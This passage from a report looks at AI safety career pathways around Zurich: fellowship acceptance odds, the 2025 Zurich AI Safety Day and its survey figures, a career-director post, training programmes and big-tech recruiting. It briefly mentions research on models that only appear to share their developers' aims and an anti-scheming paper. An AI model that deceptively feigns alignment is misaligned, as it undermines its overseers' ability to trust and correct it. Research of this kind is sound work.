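The main programme now focuses on AI, including technical safety, governance, and risks where AI and biology meet. Its fellows have ranged from an 18-year-old computer science undergraduate to a software engineer with 20 years' experience, according to Pivotal Research's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*. Häberli has announced that the next programme will start on 18 January and last at least 15 weeks.

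CHERI accepted about 25% of applicants in 2022, while Pivotal now accepts about 3%. For people discouraged by these odds, Pivotal's post *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* shows how to estimate the value of applying. The applicant adds the stipend to what the experience is worth to her, subtracts the income she would give up, and multiplies the result by her chance of getting in. She then adds £10 for what she learns by applying and subtracts the value of the time she spends on the application.

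In one of Pivotal's examples, an undergraduate has a 2% chance of being accepted. She values the stipend at £7,500 and the experience at £8,000, and would give up £3,000 of part-time income, so a place is worth £12,500 to her and a 2% chance of one is worth £250. Applying takes four hours, which she values at £80, so she comes out £170 ahead on average. A professional with a 10% chance can still come out slightly behind, because they would give up a good salary. Whether applying is worthwhile depends mostly on the value of the experience, which applicants have to guess.

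One applicant objected that many people would otherwise spend those hours on another application with better odds. The chances of admission are also probably very uneven, with a few exceptional candidates likely to get in and most others having almost no chance. Pivotal replied that applicants could account for the lost alternative by assigning a higher value to their time. It also thought the standard for the last person admitted had stayed about the same, because programmes had grown along with interest.

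By April 2026 Pivotal counted 129 alumni from seven cohorts, including the Swiss years. Some have gone to the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind or GovAI, a research group on AI governance. Others have started PhDs at universities including Oxford, Stanford and EPFL, and a handful have founded organisations such as PRISM Evals and Catalyze Impact. Pivotal's announcements do not give the number of alumni at each destination, the share who still work on catastrophic risks, or the method used to trace them. The programme accepts 3% of its applicants, so some alumni would probably have succeeded even if it had taught them nothing.

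Only the satisfaction ratings have a clear scale. Fellows gave the programme 8.8 out of 10 for quality and 9.1 for how likely they were to recommend it. Pivotal warned that such scores are easy to game and do not measure the impact of research. The 15 fellows of 2024 had given slightly higher scores, 9.17 for overall value and 9.33 for recommendation. When Pivotal Research reported those scores in November 2024, it promised a more detailed retrospective within weeks. The EA Forum's list of posts about the organisation, which runs to April 2025, does not include one.

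## From local events to a job in AI safety

When a fellowship admits 3% of its applicants, most interested people have to look for another way in. On Saturday 27 September 2025, Zurich AI Safety and BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety online, held a much larger event that was easier to get into. More than 200 people from across Europe came to ETH for ten hours of talks, workshops and conversations with possible employers. The idea came from a BlueDot discussion group, and the volunteers who organised the event had experience running a local group but little experience with conferences.

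### The Zurich AI Safety Day

The organisers wanted to attract senior professionals and motivated newcomers to the field, connect AI safety organisations in Switzerland and the rest of Europe, and give the Zurich group a basis for further work. BlueDot Impact's public invitation, *Zurich AI Safety Day*, was aimed at researchers, founders, senior people in technology and policy, students looking for a thesis topic, and Swiss AI companies.

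The organisers chose the AI safety label to reach people already working with AI. They also hoped a separate conference would give the field its own identity and make it easier to work with local organisations outside effective altruism. The organiser who wrote up the day has argued that conferences on a single cause can keep AI from crowding out other causes within the movement.

The separation was only partial. Besides Open Philanthropy's grant, the organisers had help from the events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which shared planning materials that EA Summit organisers usually use. The volunteers would have struggled to organise the event so quickly without the movement's money and experience, though a visitor could probably have spent the whole day there without hearing much about effective altruism.

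The organisers received more than 350 applications. They wanted 60% of participants to have experience in AI safety and 40% to be new to it, and newcomers made up 36.5%. The split is approximate, because it relies on how people described themselves and the organisers regarded the professional researchers as effectively new to AI safety. A mix is useful because beginners need experienced people to ask, and an event full of specialists brings nobody new into the field. Representatives of the visiting organisations thought the balance was good. Career stages also varied widely, and the largest group, early-career professionals, made up about a quarter of participants.

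The event had 14 talks and workshops, with afternoon tracks on technical research, governance and careers. Technical topics included interpretability, supervision of very capable systems, and evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Governance topics included international policy and controls on computing power. More than 20 organisations had booths at a lunchtime fair, including the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Palisade Research. BlueDot's invitation described the organisations as "all actively hiring and seeking collaborators", but there is no public count of how many hired someone they met there.

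Many of the problems arose because funding was confirmed only a month before the event. The organisers could not settle all the venue details until the grant arrived. They set up the event app late and never presented some of its networking features, which made it harder for participants to find the right people to talk to. They printed the schedule a week early and handed it out even though it had changed. Sessions of different lengths made gaps hard to fill, and some visitors went the wrong way because there was a second event in the same building.

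The organisers also contacted journalists and politicians, but none took part. The organisers did not consider involving them a core goal and were unsure what would have worked better. Involving these groups is still a problem for ZAIS, which said in its 2025 call for directors that it wanted to push the 2027 AI summit in Geneva towards safety.

They suggest that anyone planning a similar event book spare rooms, keep up to 20% of the budget in reserve, and approach familiar organisations first, because each acceptance makes the next one easier to get. They would also repeat the brunch they held for speakers the next morning, when most of the visiting organisations were still in town and had time to talk to each other.

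### How many people took a next step?

The feedback survey got 85 responses, a response rate of 34%, so the organisers must have asked about 250 people. The average rating was 4.63 out of 5, and 74% considered the day at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Respondents most often chose one-to-one meetings as among the most meaningful parts of the day (67%), followed by informal contacts (58%) and the fair (50%). Participants reported about five meaningful new connections each.

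For careers, the most important result is that 80% of survey respondents, which would be 68 people, decided on concrete next steps because of the conference. The organisers wrote that this was 80% of attendees, but they only had data on the people who answered. The share of everyone asked would be 27% if none of the 165 people who didn't answer decided on next steps, and 93% if all of them did. The true figure is probably below 80%, because people who get a lot out of a conference are more likely to fill in its survey.

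A next step can also be very small, such as sending an email or reading a paper rather than applying for a fellowship. One participant said the conversations had given them a direction when they had been feeling lost, and another had met possible PhD supervisors. Either could be the start of a career in AI safety, though neither is a career change yet. The organisers could learn far more by asking the same 68 people six months later what they had done, but they do not appear to have published such a follow-up.

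The claims became a little stronger in later publicity. In one posting for the 2026 event, the organisers described the next steps as steps in people's AI safety careers, which the original summary had not specified. They also mentioned that the 2025 conference had won "Best Event in Swiss AI Weeks", a series of more than 230 events, but left out that the award came from a local performance art group. The award brought the Zurich group some attention and a new contact, but it is not evidence that the conference helped anyone find work.

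Santos and colleagues hoped to bring more than 30 organisations and more than 300 participants to the two-day successor, the Swiss AI Safety Days, in November 2026. They promised more of the networking and career conversations that people had rated highest, a better-structured programme, more organisers and a longer planning period. These plans respond to the problems of 2025. No attendance figures, survey results or write-up seem to be public yet.

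### A paid career adviser

Conferences can introduce engineers to employers, but engineers also need help deciding whether to apply. In 2025 ZAIS had nobody paid to give this help, and Marcel Steimke of EA Switzerland posted a call for one or two directors. Once ZAIS had the money, *Zurich AI Safety is hiring a Director* listed individual career advice as the first duty. ZAIS offered CHF 75,000 a year before tax for the 14-month post, starting in May 2026.

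The director was to advise students at the two universities and experienced staff at companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft. After each conversation, the director would refer the person to suitable programmes and later check on their progress. ZAIS also wanted the director to find professors and doctoral researchers with relevant work, run the volunteer team, build ties with policy organisations and raise the money for the job to continue.

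This is a lot for one person, and the director could easily neglect the advising. Events have a set date and an audience, so they are harder to put off than a follow-up call. ZAIS does not appear to have announced who got the job, how many people the director has advised or what those people did next. The 2026 conference organisers said they had more capacity than the year before, which could mean that a paid director had started or just that they had found more volunteers.

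The contract is also short compared with the time a career change takes. If the director started on schedule, the 14 months end in June 2027. A student who asked for advice in October 2026 might apply for a summer fellowship and begin it just as the contract ends. The funder would have to decide on an extension before knowing whether the student had found a job, based on earlier signs such as applications and offers.

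The emphasis on experienced professionals makes sense. EA Switzerland already runs a career programme in small cohorts, but most participants are between 25 and 35, mainly advanced students, doctoral researchers and people early in their careers. Helping another strong student into a selective fellowship may also achieve less than it seems to. If the number of places is fixed, she displaces another applicant, and the gain is only the difference between what the two would contribute. An engineer with ten years' experience who fills a post that would otherwise have stayed empty adds more.

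Experienced people are harder to move into AI safety, however, because they have more salary to lose and employers may misjudge what they can do. A commenter on the EA Forum post *New talent is coming to AI safety* had spent more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government. Several people had told the commenter that former government employees are too rigid for AI work, although public health staff often have to make quick decisions with poor information. This is one person's experience, but an adviser in Zurich could hear similar complaints from bankers or civil servants.

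### Training outside Zurich

ZAIS named four places where the director could send people. They suit people at different stages:

- BlueDot Impact's courses require the least commitment, and a person can take one while keeping a job.
- SPAR matches people with mentors for part-time research projects, which they do remotely. It suits someone who wants to try research before giving anything up.
- ERA runs a research fellowship in Cambridge and is closer to what Pivotal offers in London.
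- MATS places junior researchers in "streams", each with its own mentor and subject. One stream in London, according to MATS's *David Lindner*, is about detecting models that only appear to share their developers' aims, and preventing the harm they could do.

A beginner could take them roughly in that order, but many people will not need all four. Someone with a doctorate in machine learning might go straight to MATS or apply for a job. Someone who has never trained a model will probably get little from a research mentor until they have learned to code experiments.

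Bootcamps can help with this. ML4Good, for example, runs a ten-day in-person course that covers deep learning and AI safety and includes a small research project. Participants can find out in that time whether they enjoy the work, though it is hardly long enough to qualify them for a research post.

People interested in policy need other contacts. ZAIS has connections with Pour Demain and the Simon Institute, two Swiss policy organisations, and with the Talos Network, which helps people into European AI policy. ZAIS said in 2025 that it wanted to introduce technical people to these organisations. These introductions could help an engineer who cares about AI's risks but does not want to do research.

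### Careers with a Zurich connection

Few people have described in public how they got from a Zurich group to a job in AI safety. Marius Wenk comes closest. Wenk studied physics at ETH and in May 2023 co-founded a student association there for research on alternative proteins. The association organised talks for around 80 people each. In January 2025 Wenk took a five-day BlueDot course on the timelines, risks and benefits of advanced AI. Wenk began a six-week internship at EA Switzerland in April and was due to attend the ML4Good bootcamp in Italy at the end of May. By 2026 Wenk was EA Switzerland's programme manager and helping to announce the second conference.

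EA Switzerland clearly contributed to this career by providing the internship and then the job. But Wenk was already interested in AI before the internship, having taken the BlueDot course. Wenk's earlier work on alternative proteins, another cause popular with effective altruists, also makes it hard to say when the movement's influence started. The job is in community building, and a local network can appear to be placing people well by filling such posts with its own members. The benefit for AI safety depends on how many others those members bring in.

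Apollo Research lists Alex Lloyd as a member of its technical staff. Lloyd co-wrote the anti-scheming paper before presenting it to the Zurich AI Safety reading group, so the session cannot have led to the research. Lloyd may have attended earlier meetings, but there is no public record of when the connection to the group began.

Two researchers from ETH spoke at a session on AI and biology at PEAKS. Elias Nehring, a computational biologist, was a research fellow at ERA, one of the programmes on ZAIS's list. Samuel Šimko worked on making language models safer and was about to start a doctorate through ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. He also spoke at the Zurich launch of EuroSafeAI, a research organisation that works on the misuse of AI, threats to democracy and the risks of many AI systems interacting. Both belong to the local scene, but their talks don't show that the groups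 got them into the field.

David Lindner wrote a doctoral thesis at ETH on how AI systems can learn safely from human feedback, then went to Google DeepMind to work on alignment, and now mentors the MATS stream described above. Lindner's homepage does not mention a Zurich group, though this does not prove that no group played a part. Still, a student can apparently become an alignment researcher through ETH and a suitable supervisor alone. If such a student also attended a few reading groups, ZAIS could count the student as a success even if it had made no difference to the student's career.

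Former members can help by saying what they think would have happened otherwise. Tristan Katz, who left Switzerland after five and a half years, publicly thanked the EA Switzerland team and expressed a firm belief that its community building makes a very large difference. Katz's opinion is worth more than a stranger's because Katz knows the group well. But people who benefited are the most likely to write a thank-you note, and members who drifted away seldom write anything.

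### The pull of the technology companies

The companies that can outbid AI safety groups for engineers also reach those engineers while they are still students. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in Zurich. As Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026) explains, the big American companies there fund research at ETH, offer its researchers internships and provide mentors for its students. Google gave the ETH AI Center CHF 500,000 in 2026, and it funded and mentored three doctoral researchers. It also recruits at a student association's hackathons and meetings. Google can therefore get to know good students years before they look for jobs.

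There are no exact figures on how many graduates go to these companies. Andreas Krause, who heads the ETH AI Center and was one of Lindner's supervisors, told the newspaper NZZ that a large share of the centre's graduates do. According to Netzwoche, NZZ calls this a brain drain. Some of these graduates work in the companies' Swiss offices and have not left the country, so the concern is partly about who benefits from their work.

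For AI safety, the job matters more than the employer's nationality. Lindner's move to Google DeepMind would count as a loss in the brain-drain debate but as a success for AI safety. Hiring an engineer to improve advertising at the same company would not help AI safety directly, though a few years there may teach her skills that a safety team needs. She may also get used to the salary and never leave. An adviser who knows both kinds of employer can help her think about this before she signs a contract.

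The AI companies also have easier access to the university's largest audiences. ETH Zurich has invited Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, to discuss the future of advanced AI with ETH professor Ana Klimovic on 10 December 2026 (*Global Lecture Series*, 2026). Students may well hear about risks there, since Anthropic often talks about them, but they will also be hearing from a possible employer.

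These offices are more attractive because people in Zurich are reluctant to leave. ERA's fellowship and Lindner's MATS stream both require time in England, which is hard for someone with a partner, children or a good job in Switzerland. BlueDot and SPAR are easier to try because participants can stay at home. They still need a job afterwards, and only some of the AI work in Zurich is about safety. Apollo Research has desks at PEAKS and EuroSafeAI started in the city, but neither is likely to hire nearly as many people as Google. Someone who wants to stay may do better to look for a safety team at a large company, or to persuade their current employer to let them work on safety part of the time.
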